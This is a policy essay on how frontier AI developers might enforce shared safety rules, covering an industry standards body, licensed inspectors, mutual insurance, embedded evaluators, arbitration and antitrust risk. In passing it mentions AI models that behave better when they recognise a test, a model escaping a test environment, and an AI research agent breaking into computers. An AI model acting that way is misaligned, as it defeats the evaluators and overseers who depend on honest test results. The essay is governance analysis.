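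Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the new body would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define how developers' existing voluntary commitments should work in practice, which could be useful because nobody had the authority to settle earlier arguments over what Google and OpenAI had promised.

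The planners had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the working group think it has too few resources. More importantly, Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. The plan so far covers how to write rules and, in part, how to detect breaches, with much less detail on how to judge or punish them.

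A member that disliked a ruling could resign and keep selling its models. Hassabis's second stage would prevent this, because a developer that refused review would lose access to the American market. But that stage needs government action, and the White House has already declined to act once. Until it acts, customers and investors would have to discourage resignation by insisting that developers be members.

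The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer and a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, lists five unresolved problems with a FINRA-style body for AI. The first is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which undermined public trust in the ratings. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but public governors can have conflicts of interest too.

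The second problem is secrecy. Unlike FINRA's examinations, tests of a frontier model could produce sensitive national security information, such as how to build a weapon. A body with early access to every developer's models would also attract spies. The article's other concerns are that foreign governments may not accept an American industry body, that developers can currently refuse access to evaluators, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk.

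To protect the body's independence, the authors would separate standard-setting, shared testing equipment and evaluation. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, so that no AI company influenced the definition of "safe", while AI companies would pay for the testing equipment. This conflicts with Hassabis's plan as quoted in The Straits Times. He expects most of the money to come from industry because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a great deal of computing power.

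The choice of leaders will also affect the body's independence. The working group reportedly considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as chair. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI testing, were possible scientific advisers. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which might make other developers doubt his neutrality. Baseball's owners gave their first commissioner wide powers because they trusted him. A body with few formal powers would need at least as much trust.

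### Meta's opposition and the plan's status

Meta does not trust the project. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against it, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) cites The Information's account that the draft order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it.

Under the plan, the Authority would not evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in its first round. Its standards might cover their models later if the models became capable enough. But a private body cannot make a non-member hand over an unreleased model. It could test an open model after release, when anyone can download it, but that would be too late to prevent the release.

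Some people in the industry worry that the Authority would become a barrier to competitors, particularly those with open models. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies writing them. The founders could address part of this criticism by publishing the entry requirements and giving outsiders seats on the board. They had not decided the membership rules when the plan became public.

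The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but do not appear to have done so by early December. Stanton reports that Amodei, whose company is one of the three founders, warned on 30 November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. His warning is consistent with his company's role as a founder if the Authority is a temporary measure, but it also gives Meta a reason to wait for the law instead of joining.

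### Licensed private inspectors

A government could require developers to submit to private inspectors instead of inspecting them itself. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this arrangement a regulatory market (*Regulatory Markets*, 2023).

In their design, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. It then licenses several private regulators that can show they are able to achieve that outcome. Every developer has to hire one. The regulator writes detailed rules, inspects the developer and punishes breaches. The government checks whether the regulator is achieving the required outcome and can revoke its licence if it is not.

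Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could attract technical staff and change their methods faster than a government agency. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. Officials would need to understand outcomes well enough to judge the regulators, but would not need to write a rule for every new training technique.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, proposed a voluntary system in which developers could ask a licensed private body to certify them. In return, the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models.

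This protection is a club benefit, and its value depends on how much developers fear being sued. If a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $400 million a year and certification costs $150 million, it gains $250 million a year by joining and loses that amount if the private body withdraws its certificate. If it expects claims of only $100 million, it will not join. Ball's plan would therefore have the most influence where courts were already likely to hold developers liable.

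California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a similar exchange. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, offered some protection from lawsuits to developers that published technical documents about their models. It included no private inspector, so a court would have had to decide, after somebody sued, whether the documents were adequate.

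Amodei supports licensed testers but rejects Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from some liability for misuse. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, and developers that passed would remain liable for the harm they caused. Developers could therefore still be penalized if an inspector missed something. Ball's approach gives developers a reason to join before any law compels them, but some victims of misuse could no longer recover their losses from a certified developer.

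### Would developers choose lenient inspectors?

A developer that can choose its inspector will be tempted to choose a lenient one, and inspectors will be tempted to be lenient to win customers. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

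The researchers changed the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution.

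That is good evidence for the objection, but it also suggests a remedy. A licensing agency could collect fees from developers and assign inspectors, instead of letting each developer hire its own. This would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, although inspectors could still compete for licences and good performance ratings. A second team could also rerun at least a sample of the tests, but repeating an evaluation of an AI model would be harder than measuring smoke again.

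Ball would instead let the government revoke the licence of a private body that ignored serious breaches. Every developer that body had certified would then lose protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body, because another client's misconduct could end its own protection.

The threat of revoking an inspector's licence would be less convincing in such a small industry. If two inspectors divided five developers between them, the one with two clients would lose half its income by offending either, and revoking the other's licence would leave most of the industry without certification. The US government faced a similar difficulty with accounting firms. Only four large ones remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, and prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005 partly because a conviction might have reduced the number to three. A licensing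 agency would need to keep a public inspector ready to take over, or the private inspectors could become too important to punish.

### An insurer that developers own together

A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, so they pay for one another's accidents. If frontier developers owned one, a careless company would cost its rivals money, so they would have a reason to inspect it. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer works this way.

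Suppose one of five members causes $10 billion of damage. It pays the first $2 billion itself, and all five share the remaining $8 billion equally. The careless developer pays $3.6 billion in all, and each of the others pays $1.6 billion.

Now suppose a safeguard costing $50 million would have cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point, reducing the expected damage by $100 million. Because the developer's own share of that saving is only $36 million, it would rather go without the safeguard. The other four members would save $64 million between them, so they have good reason to make the safeguard a condition of cover.

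Insurance can also make a company more careless, an effect economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, a developer able to pay the full $10 billion would have bought the safeguard, because it would have received the whole $100 million benefit. A developer with only $3 billion to lose before going bankrupt would not have bought it with or without insurance, so an insurer that insists on safeguards could make that developer more careful.

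Whether insurance reduces risk therefore depends on how policyholders would behave without it. Trout argues that it can help when companies would otherwise take too little care because they could not pay for the damage, face pressure from competitors, or underestimate rare disasters. All three may apply to frontier developers. The largest could probably survive a $10 billion claim, but not the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei fears.

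The insurer must also be able to observe the risk and charge for it, and the policyholder must not be able to switch to a less demanding insurer. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, doubt that insurers usually do much to make their policyholders safer. An insurer that pays to learn how to prevent accidents cannot easily stop its competitors from copying what it learns. A mutual that covered every frontier developer would avoid this problem because it would have no competitors.

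Trout would require developers to carry insurance for catastrophic accidents and leave routine claims to ordinary insurers. He would also bar a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it owned and that covered nobody else, because that insurer would be risking the developer's own money and would have no independent reason to inspect it. The legal requirement would give the mutual a strong penalty, because a developer it refused to cover could not lawfully operate.

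The mutual would be very small for the risk it carried. American law makes about $16 billion available for a nuclear accident, most of it from operators of more than 90 reactors. Five AI developers would have to share losses that might be much larger. They also use similar methods, so one newly discovered flaw could cause accidents at several of them in the same month, and none could then afford to help the others.

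The usual answer is to cap the mutual's coverage, buy insurance for the mutual, and have the government pay for losses above the cap. But the cap would weaken the mutual's incentive to prevent the worst disasters, since it would lose no more from a $500 billion accident than from one that just reached the cap. Regulators would have to deal with those risks separately.

The lack of past accidents makes AI insurance hard to price. Cyber insurers once sold many policies after asking only a short list of questions. When ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. They learned from thousands of claims that were expensive but rarely catastrophic. An AI insurer would have to learn mainly from near misses, so it would need members to report incidents such as a model escaping a test environment, even when they caused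 no loss to outsiders.

Commercial insurers have been cautious about taking on this risk. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Insurers' reluctance makes a mutual more attractive, because developers may be unable to buy enough cover elsewhere. It also suggests that the risk may be very hard for anyone to price.

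### Comparing the designs

Only the versions that a law supports would give the enforcer a penalty that a developer could not avoid by leaving.

| Design | Writes the rule | Detects a breach | Judges it | Imposes the penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer | The public, by criticism | Developers can hide failed tests |
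| Coordinated pausing, contract and shared auditor | Developers, by contract | The auditor | The auditor | The other developers, by claiming damages | Developers must agree on when to resume |
| Coordinated pausing, law | The legislature | Evaluators whom the law names | A regulator or court | The state | Needs legislation |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers jointly | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Perplexity misses gains from reasoning |
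| Standards Authority | The Authority | Outside testers, perhaps the Authority too | Undecided | Undecided | A member can leave and lose little |
| Licensed inspectors | Government sets goals, inspectors set details | The inspector | The inspector, under government review | The inspector, by withdrawing certification | Developers may choose lenient inspectors |
| Mutual insurer | The insurer | Its own inspectors | The insurer | The insurer, by raising premiums or refusing cover | Few members share very large risks |

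## How would a breach be found and a dispute decided?

A standards body, inspector or insurer can punish only breaches that somebody discovers, and many proposed AI rules cover work that outsiders never see.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see that a developer has released a model or published a safety report, but they cannot tell whether the report is accurate. They can see much less before a release. Satellite photographs can show that a data centre is growing, but not whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

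| Conduct | What outsiders can see | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The release and its date | Nothing more |
| Publishing a safety report | The report, and whether it was late | The test results behind it |
| Training a model | Data centres, chip purchases, rumours | Records of what the chips ran |
| Using a new model inside the company | Almost nothing | Usage logs and interviews with staff |
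| Protecting model weights | Little, unless stolen weights turn up | Access records and trial break-ins |

Until recently, outside testers usually received the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors a model everywhere staff use it. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

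### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants evaluators embedded in a company to see what is hidden from outsiders. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But bank supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot choose them or decide which records they see.

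Anthropic started giving a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public but may not reveal the redacted content.

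Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company plans three tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four AI research groups as outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is not comparable to an employee's.

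| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access close to that of in-house risk assessors | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results about internal-only models |

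The limit on publishing what staff say could matter a great deal. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a team skipped a test. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

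Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

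Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, based on the published terms. Those terms may be enough to judge the quality of a safety test, but an evaluator looking for a breach has to be able to follow evidence that the company did not select.

Evaluators also need time. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

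### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who examines them. Even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer depends on it for access, and may worry about losing that access after a harsh report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only computing power, equipment and a workspace. But OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

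Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, is less clearly independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Goodfire's independence is also doubtful, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

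Public disclosure of these ties helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but the evaluator still depends on the developer's goodwill. A standards body could reduce that dependence by assigning and paying evaluators itself, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. For this to work, developers would have to give up the right to reject evaluators except for specific reasons, such as a security risk.

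OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense when a developer breaks a waiting period, because the developer has nothing to repair and the waiting period may end before anyone hears of the breach.

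### Technical proof still needs a certifier

Developers might rely less on evaluators if computers could prove what a company had done. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models while they run. These methods apply directly to a rule against using a new model for research too early, because that is partly a rule about running the model. They would not detect a secret training run.

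Ansari finds that three of the twenty cannot work under industry self-regulation without an independent certifier:

- **Sealed hardware.** A protected part of a computer runs the model and signs a statement of which program it ran.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** A mathematical proof shows that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model.
- **Hardware certificates.** The hardware attaches a certificate to each output, recording how the computer produced it.

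In each case, someone has to vouch for the system that produces the proof. If Anthropic certified its own hardware, OpenAI would have to trust Anthropic, and the proof was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

This finding covers only arrangements with no independent certifier, which is how Ansari defines self-regulation. The paper accepts that an industry group could avoid the problem by setting up accredited laboratories or hiring independent auditors. Even with a certifier, the three methods would not all be usable immediately. Ansari estimates that sealed hardware is two or three years from use for this purpose and the other two methods about five to ten. The ratings are Ansari's own, although a second person checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

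Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep simpler records when they meter the use of their models for billing, and similar logs could show how heavily staff used a new model. But Ansari warns that such methods work only if the company running the model cooperates. A developer hiding a breach can delete or mislabel its logs, so an evaluator would have to check them against records the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's.

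### A complaint against Alder

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, sign a contract that requires each to wait 60 days after training a more capable model before using it for AI research. Safety testing is exempt, and other AI research may make up no more than 5 per cent of what staff ask the model to do during the wait. Any dispute goes to three arbitrators in New York.

On day 20 of Alder's wait, an embedded evaluator notices that Alder's researchers have already sent the new model 2 million requests. Alder says nearly all of the requests were safety tests.

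The evaluator must then be free to tell somebody outside Alder. Transluce can take disagreements over its terms to OpenAI's executives and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives Transluce's full report and has the power to delay a release. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the kind a waiting period covers. If Alder's evaluator worked under similar terms, Birch and Cedar might never learn of the breach. For them, the chance of detection, p in the enforcement condition, would be close to zero.

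Under the contract, the evaluator reports to a neutral officer, who files a complaint on day 25 identifying the rule, the evidence and the remedy sought. If Birch filed the complaint instead, the evaluator would have to tell a competitor about Alder's unreleased model.

The three arbitrators have not been chosen yet, so the officer first asks for an emergency order. Major arbitration bodies allow this. The American Arbitration Association appoints an emergency arbitrator within one business day, and the International Chamber of Commerce expects an emergency decision within 15 days of its arbitrator receiving the file. On day 35 the emergency arbitrator orders Alder to stop the disputed research and preserve its logs. If Alder ignores the order, the officer can ask a court to enforce it.

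An order on day 35 leaves 25 days of the 60-day wait to protect. If the wait had been only 14 days, like the one Anthropic is trying, the order would have come three weeks after it ended. A better contract would let the arbitrator restart Alder's 60 days from day 35. Alder would then have a reason to stop early, although it would still keep whatever its researchers had learned.

### Arbitrators with ties to the parties

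Alder chooses one arbitrator, the officer chooses another, and those two choose a chair. Impartial arbitrators are hard to find because almost everyone who understands frontier AI has worked for a developer, received money from one, or hopes to.

American law copes with this mainly through disclosure. In 1968 the Supreme Court set aside an award because a supposedly neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had not disclosed that one of the parties was his client. If he had, the other side could have objected or accepted him anyway. Alder and its rivals could agree on a list of acceptable arbitrators before anyone knew who would be accused. They could also choose a retired judge as chair and have the arbitrators appoint an expert to do the technical work. A university computer scientist could probably read Alder's logs, so the expert would not have to come from a frontier laboratory.

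Those logs reveal Alder's research plans, which its competitors would want to see. The expert could study them at Alder's offices and write a report for the arbitrators and the lawyers on both sides, who would promise not to show it to Birch or Cedar. METR handled secret evidence similarly in 2025, when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on this material.

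The arbitrators cannot keep the crucial evidence from the lawyers as well, because a court can set an award aside if one side had no fair chance to answer the case against it. If Alder refuses to hand over its logs, the arbitrators can assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. They can also summon a cloud company to testify and bring its usage records, which would help only if Alder rented its computers.

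### Two experts, two answers

The expert draws 400 of the 2 million requests at random and classes 60 of them, or 15 per cent, as ordinary research. Alder's expert reads the same 400 and finds 12, or 3 per cent, because he counts every experiment on controlling a model as safety testing. The limit is 5 per cent, so Alder broke the rule by the first expert's count but not by its own expert's.

A larger sample would not settle the matter, because the experts agree on what the researchers asked and disagree on how to classify it. The cotton merchants avoided such arguments by writing exact rules. Alder's contract could have required each developer to register its planned safety tests before the wait began, and counted every unregistered use as research. That rule would sometimes be unfair to a developer that discovered an urgent problem during the wait, but an outsider could apply it.

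The arbitrators also need a standard of proof. In ordinary civil cases the accuser has to show that a breach is more likely than not. The Court of Arbitration for Sport often requires more in doping and match-fixing cases, where the judges must be "comfortably satisfied" that the athlete is guilty. If Alder's arbitrators thought a breach 60 per cent likely, Alder would lose under the first standard and probably win under the second. The arbitrators could reasonably use the lower standard for an order to stop, which would delay Alder by a few weeks, and the higher one for suspension or a large payment.

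### Collecting on the award

If the arbitrators rule against Alder, they must then decide what it owes, and contract law may keep that amount too low to deter a breach. If early research was worth $60 million to Alder and evaluators catch half of such breaches, the payment has to exceed $120 million to make cheating unprofitable. But Birch and Cedar might be able to prove losses of only $20 million. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, because they regard it as a penalty. Alder would make that argument to the arbitrators, who might accept it. The members would be safer relying partly on a non-monetary penalty, such as a longer wait for Alder's next model.

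Once the arbitrators sign an award, a court will usually enforce it. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, the winner has a year to ask a judge to confirm it, and the loser has three months to ask a judge to set it aside. The judge can set it aside only on narrow grounds, such as corruption, evident bias, refusing to hear important evidence, or deciding matters the parties never submitted. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the parties cannot agree to a broader review under the Act. A judge might still refuse to enforce an agreement that broke competition law.

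Once a court confirms the award, officials can seize Alder's money if it refuses to pay, and a judge can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order. Alder cannot escape by resigning if the contract still covers breaches committed while it was a member. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce foreign awards on similar terms. With this help, which the judge at the Champagne fairs lacked, a contract among developers could have real force against a member that stayed within reach of the courts.

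Slow rulings are a bigger problem. International Chamber of Commerce cases that reached a final award in 2020 took 26 months on average. The cotton arbitrators were far quicker, but their slowest case took longer than the 48 days between Anthropic's two model releases in autumn 2026. By the time arbitrators rule on Alder's case, Alder may have built and sold a successor using the disputed research.

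### People outside the contract

Suppose one of Alder's research agents, running on the new model, had also broken into a hospital's computers. The hospital signed no contract with Alder, so it could not join the arbitration or collect any of the award. It could sue separately, but it might not know whom to sue because arbitration is usually private. The developers could also settle in secret, as two clothing brands did with the unions in Bangladesh. If all three developers were breaking the rule, none of them would have much reason to complain about the others. A neutral officer who can bring complaints without a member's permission would reduce these dangers, and so would a duty to publish awards with trade secrets removed.

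Private agreements and settlements among developers do not stop governments from acting against them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a federal agency could sue an employer over its treatment of a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the agency had not signed it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

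A court or arbitrator could order Alder to shelve or delete a model that came out of the forbidden work, but could not make its researchers forget what they learned. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, is a precedent: it required Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed from its users' photographs. But Alder would argue that its successor model owed little to those first 35 days, and this would be hard to disprove. If Alder had already published the weights, an order to delete them would not bind the thousands of strangers who had downloaded a copy.

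## Is joint enforcement a cartel?

The contract between Alder, Birch and Cedar may be illegal, because it commits three competitors to holding back their own research. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete, usually by fixing prices or limiting output. It has to catch and punish members who undercut the agreed price, so it needs much the same monitoring and penalties as a safety body.

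### Can a group enforce good rules without enforcing bad ones?

Tyler Cowen (1992) raised the problem in *Law as a Public Good*, an article about an imaginary society with no state, where people hire private agencies to protect them. The agencies would need a shared system for settling disputes between their customers. An agency outside the system would struggle to attract customers, because it could settle disputes only by fighting. Members could therefore threaten to exclude any agency that cut its prices, and could keep out newcomers. Cowen and Daniel Sutter (1999) generalized the argument in *The Costs of Cooperation*. They argued that a group able to punish members for breaking a useful rule can also punish them for refusing to collude.

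The diamond club's expulsion of Martin Rapaport, apparently over his price list, fits this argument.

Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham (2003) replied in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* that a rule members want to keep differs from a price agreement that each wants to break. Suppose several banks agree on one format for electronic payments. A bank that used its own format would cut itself off, so nobody has to police the rule. If the same banks agree to charge $30 for an overdraft, each would like to charge $28 and take the others' customers. Their success in keeping a shared payment format therefore isn't evidence that they could fix prices.

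The gain from cheating, g in the enforcement condition, is zero or negative for the payment format and positive for the price. Some safety norms resemble the payment format. A developer gains nothing by using its own form for incident reports, and it has its own reasons to protect its model weights. But a test that delays a release is tempting to skip, and a pacing agreement is even more tempting to break, because each developer does best if the others wait and it does not. In that respect a pacing agreement has the same structure as a price agreement, even if it benefits the public. An agreement among factories to stop dumping waste in a river also has this structure, because each factory is tempted to keep dumping.

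Caplan and Stringham's reply therefore works best for norms that need little enforcement. Developers would want auditors and penalties mainly for rules they are tempted to break, and Cowen's argument applies to those rules.

A body strong enough to enforce safety tests may also be strong enough to run a cartel. In the first worked example, a penalty worth 27 was enough to protect a safety test even though rivals caught only half of all breaches. Suppose the members also fix prices, and one of them would gain 20 by cutting its price. If the others notice nine cuts in ten because customers talk about prices, the expected loss is 24.3. This exceeds the gain, so the price agreement holds as well. The same penalty did not protect a pacing agreement that offered an equal gain from a breach.

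The formula leaves out the fact that price-fixers cannot punish anyone openly. A safety body can announce that it has suspended a member for skipping a test, but suspending a member openly for offering a discount would give prosecutors evidence of price-fixing.

### Automatic illegality and a weighing of effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement between at least two parties, so a developer that slows down on its own does not violate it.

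Judges treat some agreements as automatically illegal, or illegal per se, including agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The judge asks only whether the defendants made the agreement, not why they made it.

Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. The challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the challenger can answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Defendants win most of these cases.

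Holland & Knight considers the choice between the two methods decisive for a pacing agreement. If a court saw the agreement as a bare promise to restrict output, the firm thinks a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. For an antitrust violation, a company can be fined $100 million and an executive imprisoned for ten years, although prosecutors generally keep criminal charges for the automatically illegal agreements. Customers can sue for three times their losses, and one defendant may have to pay the whole sum.

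The US government has previously challenged an alleged agreement to slow down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year and promised to stop any such conduct, so no court decided whether the agreement would have been automatically illegal.

### When private punishment becomes a boycott

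The Supreme Court considered a group much like a private enforcement body in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Guild's members designed and made most of the more expensive dresses sold in the United States. They wanted to stop makers of cheaper dresses from copying their designs, which neither copyright nor patent law protected. More than 12,000 shops signed agreements to cooperate.

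The Guild did all four jobs of enforcement. It registered its members' designs and sent inspectors into shops to look for copies. Its trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy. Members then refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies, and the Guild audited members' books and fined those who broke the boycott.

The Court upheld an order against the Guild, objecting that the Guild had set itself up as a private government with its own rules and courts. It held that the regulator did not need to hear evidence that the boycott was reasonable. The case also supports Cowen and Sutter, because the Guild, besides fighting copying, limited the discounts its members could offer and helped local groups decide on which days shops could hold special sales.

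The Court has since become more tolerant of expulsion. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest bought their stock. The cooperative expelled one shop without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, because the shop had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed in order to compete. Unless a plaintiff shows one of these, a judge has to weigh the expulsion's effects on competition.

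A safety body can therefore expel a member with little legal risk if membership hardly matters, but then expulsion hardly deters anyone. If members get something essential, such as access to most of the world's cloud computing, the threat of expulsion is strong, but the legal risk is higher. That risk is not prohibitive. In 1961 a federal judge upheld the National Basketball Association's ban on Jack Molinas, who had bet on his own team, because the ban plainly served the honesty of the games. A safety body that gave a developer a fair hearing and then expelled it for faking test results would have a similar argument.

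The same reasoning applies to the suppliers and customers who could penalise a developer. A cloud company may generally refuse to serve a developer it considers unsafe. If several agree to refuse, their agreement could count as a boycott.

### Safety as a defence

Developers would defend a pacing agreement on grounds of safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried that defence in 1978. Its ethical code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

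The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that a profession which thinks competition is dangerous in its field must take the matter to Congress. The Court did not dispute that bad engineering kills people. Twelve years later it held that lawyers for poor defendants in Washington had automatically broken antitrust law by refusing new cases until the city paid them more, although higher pay might well have improved their clients' defence.

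A judge can still consider safety if a rule makes competition work better. For example, a hospital cannot easily tell which of two models is less likely to leak patients' records, and a common test would help it choose. A slowdown would mostly protect people who aren't buying the models, so the case for it is closer to the engineers' argument. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a judge might be reluctant to treat such an agreement like a fee rule. But developers would be taking a large risk if they relied on that reluctance.

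Section 1 would still apply if a separate organisation controlled the rule. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), football clubs had licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, and the Court still treated the company's decisions as an agreement among the clubs. A decision of the planned Standards Authority could likewise count as an agreement among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Court added that clubs have to cooperate to put on games, so judges should usually weigh the effects of their agreements. Frontier developers have a weaker claim to this treatment because they have no joint product.

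### What existing laws protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984 gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must weigh a venture's effects and cannot condemn it automatically. If the partners notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. Developers could use the law for joint work on detecting deception in models, for example. But it generally does not cover a pacing agreement, because the partners in such an agreement promise to restrict the research they each do outside the venture.

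In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards, provided they are open, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. The protection does not cover the companies that take part, so the Standards Authority might qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed.

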